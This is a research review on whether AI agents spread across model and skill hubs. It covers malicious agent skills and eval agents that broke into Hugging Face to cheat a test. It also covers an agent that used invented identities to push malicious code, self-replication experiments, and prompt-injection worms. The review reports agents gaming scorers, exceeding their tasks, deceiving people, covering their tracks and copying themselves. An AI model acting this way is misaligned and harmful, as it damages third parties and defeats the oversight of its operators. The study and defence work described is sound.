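An operator can also change what an installed skill does without publishing a new version, if the skill fetches instructions or code from an outside server each time it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such dependencies in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. Their main example was a non-malicious skill from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that fetched fresh instructions every few hours. They estimated that its operator could have used it to take control of 1.5 million users'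 agents, though no agent would have passed anything to another.

### Has any model or skill copied itself?

Most of the 703 skills in Guo and colleagues' collection were conventional malware packaged as agent skills. Of the 703, 86.3% required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, and 86.6% served mainly to deliver a malicious program. The rest included 33 that stole credentials directly and 18 that copied private data. About a third of the collection targeted cryptocurrency users.

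Only twelve skills, or 1.7%, tried to manipulate the agent itself. One made the attacker's code run at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Another tried to override the agent's other instructions and stop it from explaining its actions.

Two of the twelve skills come closest to self-copying. They tried to give the agent a new identity and purpose, and their instructions included collecting other agents' prompts and spreading the project to those agents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also found these two skills and report that both belonged to one account and took no malicious action as such. The skills did add hidden text to the agent's messages and try to weaken its safety rules.

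Neither team reports an agent that obeyed the instruction to spread, or a second agent that picked up the project from the first. A second agent that did so might have counted as a new unit. The two skills are evidence that somebody wanted agents to spread a message and had no trouble publishing the attempt on a public hub.

None of these studies of malicious models and skills reports one that copied itself to another publisher's account. Most of them examined files and did not follow what happened on users' machines, so such copying could have gone undetected. But a skill that published copies of itself through its victims' accounts should have left similar skills from many unrelated publishers on the hub. The studies instead found hundreds of similar skills from one or two accounts.

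## Have AI agents attacked hubs on their own initiative?

At least twice in July 2026, AI agents attacked a hub or its users without anyone telling them to. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a project on GitHub. Both sets of agents had a hacking exercise to complete, but no person picked these targets. By contrast, people planned the ClawHub campaigns and wrote the npm worms' rules in advance.

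Even an attack by hundreds of agents may not come from a self-propagating population, so it helps to check whether the agents in each incident recruited others, created new ones or persisted after a shutdown.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. Each agent was given a program with a known weakness and had to exploit that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a commercial package manager. OpenAI ran it internally as a mirror, which is a server that stores and serves copies of a hub's artifacts.

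About 1,200 of the agents used this mirror as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted over 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. They did the investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards turned off for the test.

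Many of the agents on the board had a task that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject such flags, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's set-up had no such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

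The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other test runs there. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on the site and shared them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal internal data, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part in all.

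The two main accounts differ on the agents' motive. According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face reconstructed around 17,600 of the agents' actions and concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. Their explanation seems better because they had the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face did not. On both accounts, the agents broke into a hub to cheat on a test.

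The reasoning also shows that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because they expected the results to help everyone on the board and partly because they were generally willing to help other agents. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. At least one refused after concluding that the uploads were malicious.

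### Whether altered software reached users

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. The company also checked its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and found them clean. In a later analysis, again as quoted by Schneier, it found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently linked to the test or a similar one, and some operational records of search queries.

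These findings cover only what was released. A blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the agents could still have had the power to change something. They did have that power, at least for a while. OpenAI reports that on 13 July agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, proposed the change for inclusion and triggered an automatic job that ran code. The change was never merged or released.

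In a similar case inside OpenAI, an agent began working on 9 July to replace a trusted test image in the company's own mirror with one that agents controlled, and it succeeded. Any later job that requested the trusted image could have received the replacement, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

The agents published malicious datasets on Hugging Face using other people's credentials, as the npm worms do to publish on npm. But the datasets targeted Hugging Face's own servers, and downloading one would not have given a user a working agent.

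### The message board that came back

OpenAI had already shut down an earlier message board before the one in July. The dates, mostly from OpenAI's account, show that the shutdown helped only briefly.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the mirror asking other agents for a missing file |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the tests |
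| 4 July | Heavy agent activity makes the mirror unavailable |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a rebuilt mirror, which erases the old messages |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents using a different model find leftovers from the earlier ones and regain administrator access |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops the tests and disables 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |
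| 23 July | OpenAI reports the research model's family shut down and locks away its weights |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version still running and shuts it down |

The first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages by 17:00 the next day. The agent that founded the main board later that evening didn't know about this exchange, so agents seem to have thought of messaging each other at least twice in one day.

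The research model had been in training while agents had access to the earlier board, and OpenAI's review found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels to work together. That tendency remained in the model's weights after the messages were erased, so no agent had to survive the wipe for a board to reappear. When OpenAI started new agents from the same weights and gave them hard tasks and a shared server, they built a board again.

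The events of 19 July had a different cause. Those agents came from another internal model and found what they needed in files that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's rebuild could not have removed the files because it happened before they were created. The files persisted, although the agents that made them may have stopped running days before.

In both cases OpenAI supplied the new agents. The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents can persist against their operator's wishes, because OpenAI was still starting more of them for most of this time. It is better evidence that clearing one server may not be enough if OpenAI runs the same model again.

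### Recruits, but no new agents

The agents certainly recruited other agents. About ten hours after the main board appeared, its founder met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and handed over its notes. The newcomer sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

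Under Crawley and Tanaka's definition, an existing AI system that joins and can help add others counts as a new unit. Many agents on the board would qualify, because anything they posted could draw in the next agent that found it. It also seems right to count them separately rather than as one coordinator's subagents, because they had their own tasks and budgets, and some continued after the coordinators had stopped.

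The board's growth doesn't look like an epidemic, though. It gained 53 agents in its first three hours and only 23 in the next three. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched further batches of agents on those days. Agents also tended to find the board by themselves while looking for a way to cheat. A reproduction number calculated from the daily totals would therefore reflect OpenAI's launch schedule as well as recruitment.

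Neither report's main findings include evidence that agents created other agents. Wijk and colleagues concluded that nearly all the attackers, and possibly all of them, had started with an ExploitGym task from OpenAI. The script that the agents installed on Hugging Face's systems fetched commands and sent back results, so it extended their reach without creating another agent.

During the attack, the agents' models ran on OpenAI's computers, and only the channel for sending commands moved. Hugging Face's first description, which mentioned a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and "self-migrating" control, could easily give the impression that the agents themselves were moving from server to server.

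Schneier asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm, a program that got out of control after a student released it in 1988. He was asking why nobody had charged OpenAI with a crime, and the comparison may be fair on that point. But the two are very different as cases of spread. The Morris worm copied itself from computer to computer, so its author couldn't stop it by switching off his own machine.

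At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of OpenAI's agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as leading coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know which. Activity on the board then fell sharply. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had stopped working and waited.

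### How much the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not assess whether agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

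OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in the report. They took no payment but used around $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

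There was far too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise it. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not notice it lying but could not rule that out. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests.

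The board's message count is probably the most reliable finding, because it comes from a copy of the board itself. The team also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. Explanations of why agents acted depend much more on what the model selected and how it summarized it.

Outside critics have mostly objected to the terms OpenAI set for the investigation. One argued that the company had imposed very restrictive conditions and then taken credit for an independent investigation, and that investigators of serious AI incidents need the same access and editorial freedom as those who examine transport accidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. According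 to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions limited the agents to the intended weakness, but readers need the full wording to judge how far the agents acted on their own initiative, since it could have ruled out, or seemed to invite, a search beyond the test.

Forlini also stressed how late OpenAI found out. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had made it public four days before OpenAI found out. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

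### The AI Security Institute's incident

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions in ten of the runs that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations.

Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, and the other two came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine runs, about a fifth of the 43 in which AISI used that model. The actions were not independent of one another, because most belonged to one long effort by one agent.

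That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was also suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

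AISI found no real-world harm, but it judged that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert. The attempt resembles the seeded campaigns on model and skill hubs, except that an agent chose the target and invented the false identities. The attempt needed one person's approval and didn't get it. A hub that publishes uploads without review would not have required that approval.

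Some of what the agents did looks like recruitment. One left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used these. An agent also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read them, and to persuade strangers or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI does not report that any outside AI system joined in.

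The agents that did pick up the messages were ones AISI had started for the same exercise. AISI's summary doesn't show whether they then recruited others, and it describes no agent creating another. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, and no agent tried to break out of the isolated environment. As at OpenAI, the accounts and files from the runs remained after the runs ended. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove them.

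AISI warns against reading too much into the incident, because its settings were deliberately permissive. It had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The agents had no instructions against deceiving people or using real websites. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

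It is also unclear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, because AISI's evidence was mixed. An agent that mistakes a GitHub maintainer for a character in an exercise is still dangerous to the maintainer, but its behaviour may be a poor predictor of what the same model would do in ordinary use.

### hackerbot-claw and the forecast of an agent worm

The earlier hackerbot-claw campaign attacked open-source projects in February 2026. In one attack, hackerbot-claw used planted instructions to manipulate an AI agent that reviewed proposed code changes. In the 5 March blog post *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026), who works on secure software at Spritely, briefly discusses the campaign as early evidence of agents similar to OpenClaw acting maliciously.

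Hackerbot-claw's autonomy is much less certain than that of the agents in the July incidents. OpenAI and AISI had started those agents themselves and could read what they did step by step. Lemmer-Webber's post includes no such record for hackerbot-claw, and an attacker's choice of name is weak evidence of autonomy. A person might have picked the projects and left only the individual steps to a model. The post also doesn't describe hackerbot-claw creating agents or surviving a shutdown, or the manipulated reviewer recruiting others.

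The post's main example is a compromised release of Cline, an AI coding tool. The release installed OpenClaw, with full access, on about 4,000 users' machines before anyone detected it. This comes closer to creating new agents than anything in the July incidents, because a download from a hub left agent software on strangers' computers. But OpenClaw apparently came with no instructions, so the agents sat idle and created no others, which makes their reproduction number zero.

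Lemmer-Webber expected the next step to be a worm driven by an AI model. It would start in an open-source project that used AI to review or write code, spread to other projects with credentials found on its victims' machines, and probably change its technique between attacks. In the title of the piece, Lemmer-Webber described this as "months away, if that".

Within six months, most of these features had appeared, but in separate cases. The Shai-Hulud worms kept using stolen credentials to spread between projects, but they still followed fixed rules. OpenAI's agents invented and combined techniques as they went and shared credentials with one another, but they never installed a working copy of themselves on anyone else's computer. AISI's agent targeted an open-source project, as Lemmer-Webber had predicted, but failed to get past the first maintainer.

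None of these incidents fulfils the forecast. An agent worm would have to set up a working agent on a victim's machine, and that agent could then do the same to the next victim. The worm would also have to keep spreading without a laboratory supplying the agents.

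## Do agents copy themselves or infect one another in experiments?

In laboratories, agents have set up working agents on other machines, a step missing from the public incidents, and some of those new agents have set up more. In other experiments, instructions have passed from agent to agent along chains of up to eight. Researchers started the spread deliberately each time, and none of these experiments ran on a live hub.

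An agent that copies itself needs a new computer to run on, while an infection needs only an agent that someone else is already running. Copying and infection can both add units in Crawley and Tanaka's sense.

### What a copy needs

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The agent has to copy its weights, application code and software environment to a computer powerful enough to run the model. The spread continues only if the replica can replicate itself too.

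Researchers test the steps of self-replication separately because an agent can manage one and fail at the next. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark by Black and colleagues, covers obtaining resources, getting model weights out of the system that stores them, installing them on another computer and persisting there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same year, passed more than half the time on 15 of its 20 groups of tasks.

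That score overstates how reliably agents succeed, because it counted a task as passed if any of ten attempts worked. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in fifteen will pass about half the time. RepliBench also never tested whether an agent could do all the steps in a row.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) comes from Palisade Research, which studies what AI agents can do. In over 1,000 runs, the researchers told an agent to break into a deliberately weak server and install a working model there. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused.

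| Model | Took full control of the server | Got the weights onto it | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The Claude models had less trouble breaking into the server than getting a copy running. Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 runs but got a copy running in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, got a copy running in 29 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of its runs, and two earlier GPT-5 models never did.

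The Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. The 81% therefore measures how well a strong agent can set up a different model. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them succeeded a third of the time.

Leaving out refusals also raises some of the rates substantially. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those would cut its rate to 15%. Refusals matter less for open models, because anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse.

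### Whether the copy can copy itself

Air and colleagues tested whether the copies could keep spreading by saving the state of a captured server and launching the next attack from there. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of first steps, 9% of second and 6% of third, again without refusals. The target changed at each step, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean later copies were worse.

If an agent made only one attempt at each step, these rates would produce an unbroken chain of three copies about once in a thousand tries. But a real agent could keep trying. At a 9% success rate, it would need about eleven attempts for each success, so its reproduction number would depend on how long it lasted and how many vulnerable servers it could find.

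The team also ran a chain without saved states, using the smaller Qwen3.6-27B on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After a single instruction, the first agent copied itself to the second machine, that copy attacked the third, and the next copy attacked the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. This shows that repeated copying is possible, but one successful chain isn't enough to estimate how often it would work.

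In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. The agents published nothing on Hugging Face, but it supplied the largest part of the copy. An agent built on a popular open model may therefore need to transfer only its instructions and tools.

Outside experts doubted that the result would carry over to real networks. They told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence added that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate this way.

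In Air and colleagues' experiments, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company takes days to detect an intruder. Companies that run AI models routinely move model files, and the larger Qwen model, at about 119 gigabytes, would not stand out much on a server that already hosts models. However, few servers on the internet have suitable graphics processors (GPUs), and the team thinks that finding ones an agent can break into is probably the main obstacle. They didn't test this, because they told each agent which server to attack.

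### A worm that works out its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. They tested its spread through an isolated, simulated company network of 33 machines in 15 runs of seven days each.

On average, the worm correctly identified a weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started working copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. It reached half the network in about five days. The copies went on to make more copies, for five generations on average and seven at most. (The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but this seems to be 23.1 as a share of 31.3. As a share of all 33 machines it is 70%.)

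The worm's model examined each machine and wrote an attack for it instead of choosing from a fixed list. These attacks worked in 44% of attempts. Most failures came from faulty code. When one copy failed, another could try again later. Sometimes an agent rewrote its own program after a failure, which the fixed-code npm worms could not do.

The worm could also use public notices of weaknesses disclosed after its model was trained. On three extra machines with such weaknesses, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded.

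The paper describes the worm as running on stolen computing power, but the main runs did not fully test this. The team had only 30 GPUs for all its simulated networks, so every copy of the worm used a model running on a shared pool in the laboratory. Capturing a machine labelled as having a GPU added an agent but no computing power.

In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed its model and started a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm therefore captured computing power and spread through a network, but in separate tests. The main runs can't show whether a growing population could keep running on the computing power it captured, and Guan and colleagues accept that their spread times may be optimistic for this reason.

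Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy there 88% of the time. This is far better than the Qwen models did in Air and colleagues' tests, but Guan and colleagues had given their agents special tools for the job because the model kept making mistakes without them. A human attacker could also give a worm such tools.

The network was unusually easy to attack because every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach all the others, and no active defences were running. On the paper's web page, Guan and colleagues call this flat layout a worst case and say that even basic divisions within a network would substantially limit the worm. They also deliberately gave the worm no means of concealment, which made it easier to detect than a criminal's version might be. In the paper they argue that these limits reflect the prototype's immaturity but don't undermine the basic finding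 that such a worm can sustain itself. That seems right for spread between vulnerable machines, but less certain for computing power.

### Would agents copy themselves unasked?

Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate, and Guan and colleagues built theirs to spread. Both experiments therefore measure the agents' ability to spread, not their inclination. AISI has also tested ability, using tasks that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls "simplified self-replication". According to Air and colleagues, success on these tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no spontaneous attempts.

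*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), cited by Air and colleagues, found that over half the models tested tried to replicate when they controlled a computing cluster and had an operational problem to solve. In that setting, starting more copies may look like ordinary maintenance. This differs from breaking into a stranger's server, which the agents in the July incidents did without instructions. Those agents did not install copies of themselves.

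### Instructions that spread through messages and skills

An infection can spread without moving a model. In Zhang, Wei and colleagues' *AgentWorm* (2026), the attack is a set of instructions that an OpenClaw agent stores in its startup files and then passes on. The researchers ran 2,250 trials on five models. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the instructions, carried out the harmful task after a restart and passed the instructions on during an ordinary conversation.

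Each trial allowed up to three attempts, and 63% of trials succeeded. The rate was 84% for Minimax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on the first attempt in 22% of trials.

The researchers also let infections spread for up to five hops, each from one agent to the next. They ran 30 such chains for each way of passing on the instructions.

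| How the instructions travelled | Success in single trials | Success per hop in chains | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a skill | 82% | 96% | 4.8 hops |
| Through a web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| In a direct message | 55% | 74% | 3.0 hops |

Messages spread least well along the chains because each agent rewrote the text, making it vaguer and less commanding. A skill or web page stays the same when agents pass on a reference to it. The chains appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the default model and the easiest to infect, so other models would probably have produced shorter chains.

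The skill result matters most for hubs, but the experiment didn't cover everything that would happen on a hub. Zhang and colleagues installed the skills on their own test system beforehand, so none had to pass ClawHub's checks or attract users. Infected agents also recommended the same skill to others rather than publishing new ones, so each chain depended on a single skill.

Once stored, the instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped the harmful task but hardly affected the spread, as 70% of agents still passed the instructions on, compared with 76% before. A monitor that checks only for damage would miss agents that pass the instructions on without carrying out the harmful task.

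Running the agent's tools in an isolated environment stopped the infection completely, because its changes never reached the real startup files. OpenClaw already offers this setting, but none of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse enabled it.

The researchers expect real spread to be slower than in their tests, because people may notice odd requests and the requests may get lost in busy channels. The same caveat applies to their projection for 40,000 agents, which uses infection rates from those tests.

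### Spread through shared documents

In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026), each simulated person has an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants never message one another. One assistant reads a poisoned document, remembers its instructions, and adds them to a later document that another person's assistant reads.

In 36 simulated groups of three to twelve people, one poisoned document spread its planted goal to 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Not all of them kept the instructions for passing the goal on. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only 71% did, which is the better figure for counting units.

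The study then simulated three groups of 30 people, with three poisoned documents in each. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 77–100% of those running the other three models. The longest chain had eight hops.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers set up the groups. They scheduled the larger simulations so that the attack could reach every assistant through several documents, because they wanted to avoid outbreaks that died out or spread to every assistant trivially. Real colleagues may share far fewer files.

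The main results also rely on an outside service run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent their documents to this service, which put a clean copy of the instructions back in. The researchers tested only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the service. In that test, one poisoned document fully infected 21% of assistants, and only 12% of runs reached a third hop, mostly because assistants left the instructions out of what they wrote.

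*Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that the assistants still do the copying, because they write the goal and the instructions into each document before the service restores the wording. The paper's examples support this. But an outbreak is easier to interrupt if it needs one server to keep its instructions intact, and according to the paper, blocking access to the server would stop this version.

The work needed to find instructions that spread varied widely between models. An AI search agent, with some human guidance, needed 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model, and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped searching on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. They expect that a longer search would have succeeded, as it did for Luna, but this is untested.

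### How uneven the spread was

The larger simulations make it possible to trace who infected whom. Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average (the reproduction number, R), depending on the model. For those infected in the next 15 steps, R fell below one for every model, mainly because few uninfected assistants were left.

Across all twelve runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no one, and the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Late infections explain part of this, because those assistants had little time to infect others. But even among assistants infected by step 30, 43% infected no one.

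Epidemiologists describe this unevenness with a dispersion parameter, k. In the usual model, the number of others each case infects has a mean of R and a variance of R + R²/k, so a smaller k means fewer cases cause more of the infections. The chance that a case infects nobody is (1 + R/k)^(−k).

Pooling all four models gives an early R of 1.66 and a k of 0.79, which means about 41% of cases would infect no one. With the same R but a very large k, cases would differ only by chance and the share would be 19%. Estimates of k for SARS and COVID-19 lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.6, and the simulated outbreaks for Kimi-K2.6 (0.37) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.62) are in or near this range. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no unevenness beyond chance, and none of its assistants infected more than three others.

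The generation interval is the time between an assistant's infection and the infections it causes. Its median was ten time steps in the pooled data. Two outbreaks with the same R can grow at very different speeds if one has a shorter interval, so defenders can't tell from R alone how long they have to respond. Here the interval mostly reflects how often the simulation gave each assistant a task, so it can't be converted into hours or days on a hub.

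All these estimates rest on three runs per model. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest R, 2.1, but that figure would be about 1.4 without one assistant that infected 19 others. The uneven spread is more believable than these estimates, because the npm worms also spread unevenly. In one simulated run, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections.

### What would be different on a public hub

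A hub could make infection easier in one respect, because a popular package or skill reaches far more readers than a report passed between colleagues. In the shared-document tests, limited exposure held the spread back. Assistants that read an infected document adopted its goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of reads by uninfected assistants involved such a document.

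Publishing would be harder, however, because an agent needs a credential to release anything on npm or ClawHub, whereas the simulated assistants wrote documents for other people as part of their normal work. None of these experiments had an agent obtain a publishing credential and use it to publish an artifact that infected the next agent. The Shai-Hulud worms routinely obtained credentials and used them to spread through published packages, but they ran fixed code.

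EVOMAL, by Wu and colleagues (2026), tested a setting closer to a hub but had less success. It poisoned the skill files that coding agents reuse, and also tested whether the attack could spread through social media posts. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attack never reached a second hop through the posts.

Computing power is another difference, because most machines that install a package could not run the models in the copying experiments at a useful speed. An agent could avoid this by using a stolen key to a company's hosted model, an option Guan and colleagues deliberately kept out of their worm. Shai-Hulud 2.0 leaked keys of this kind, but the issuing company can cancel them.

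Agents on a hub would also run many different models, while every simulated group in the shared-document study used just one, with instructions tuned to it. AgentWorm used the same templates on all five of its models and still succeeded at least 40% of the time, so a mixed population would not necessarily be safe, though more of its agents might fail to pass the infection on.

The biggest gap in these experiments is that no defenders removed agents while the infection spread, so the results give no realistic estimate of the loss rate. Guan and colleagues' worm took five days to reach half of a small network, whereas publishers and npm removed the main sources of Shai-Hulud 2.0 within a day. A worm that changes its methods might last longer than one with fixed code.

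## When would such a population grow, and when would it die out?

The laboratory results can't show whether a population would grow, because they don't include a realistic loss rate. Epidemiologists and ecologists have simple equations for the balance between additions and losses, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI agents.

### Infection rate and time to removal

In the simplest model, the reproduction number R is the rate at which an infected artifact causes new infections, multiplied by the time it stays live. Suppose an infected package version causes 0.125 new infections an hour, or one every eight hours. If it stays live for 24 hours, R is 0.125 × 24 = 3, and the outbreak grows. If the hub removes it after six hours, R is 0.125 × 6 = 0.75, and the outbreak shrinks. The threshold is eight hours, when each version causes one new infection and R is 1.

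Outbreaks with the same R can grow at different speeds. If removals come at random times, after 24 hours on average, the number of live infections grows by 0.125 − 1/24, or about 0.083, per infection per hour. It then doubles roughly every eight hours. A worm that infected ten times as fast, but whose infections lasted a tenth as long, would also have an R of 3, but it would double every 50 minutes.

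The infection rate is a product of several factors. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, splits R for agents into two factors: how many agents receive an unsafe plan from an affected agent before that agent recovers, and the chance that a recipient adopts the plan.

A registry worm's rate has three factors. With 50 installations an hour, a usable publishing credential on one machine in 2,000 and five packages per credential, the rate is 50 × 1/2,000 × 5 = 0.125 new infections an hour. (These numbers are invented.)

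A large audience can make up for a low chance of infecting each agent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, considers a forum where every agent reads every post. In that forum, making each agent ten times harder to infect doesn't reduce spread if the audience also grows tenfold. A popular package works similarly because a single release reaches everyone who updates.

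### Outbreaks that die by chance

An outbreak with an R above one may still fail, because the first infected package might disappear before anybody with a credential installs it.

Let x be the chance that an outbreak starting from one infection dies out. If removals come at random moments and R is 3, the infection has a 3/4 chance of causing another before it is removed and a 1/4 chance of being removed first. If it causes another, the lines starting from both infections must die out, so x = 1/4 + 3/4 × x². The solution below one is x = 1/3. For any R above 1, the chance is 1/R.

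The answer changes a lot if some infections cause far more new ones than others. The dispersion parameter k, used earlier for the simulated outbreaks, describes this unevenness. R is 3 throughout the table.

| How infections differ | Chance that one introduction dies out |
|---|---|
| All last exactly 24 hours and differ only by luck | 6% |
| Removal comes at random, after 24 hours on average | 33% |
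| Very uneven, with k = 0.1, near the low end of estimates for SARS and COVID-19 | 84% |

The npm worms were probably closer to the bottom row, since fewer than one in ten machines infected with Shai-Hulud 2.0 passed it on. A worm like this may fail several times before it causes a large outbreak, so a failed first release is weak evidence that the next one will fail. If each introduction has an 84% chance of failing, five independent ones would all fail only about 41% of the time.

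### Why cases can keep appearing when R is below one

If R is 0.75, one introduction leads to 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 infections in total, and then the outbreak ends. But if somebody introduces the worm once a day, there will be four new infections a day for as long as the introductions continue. If each infection lasts six hours, an average of one is live at any given time.

A small population can appear to persist on its own when a continuing source keeps adding new infections. Shai-Hulud 2.0 had a month-long tail of infections that looked similar, but most of them came from one infected editor add-on. Removing infections faster makes such a tail smaller, but ending it requires stopping the source.

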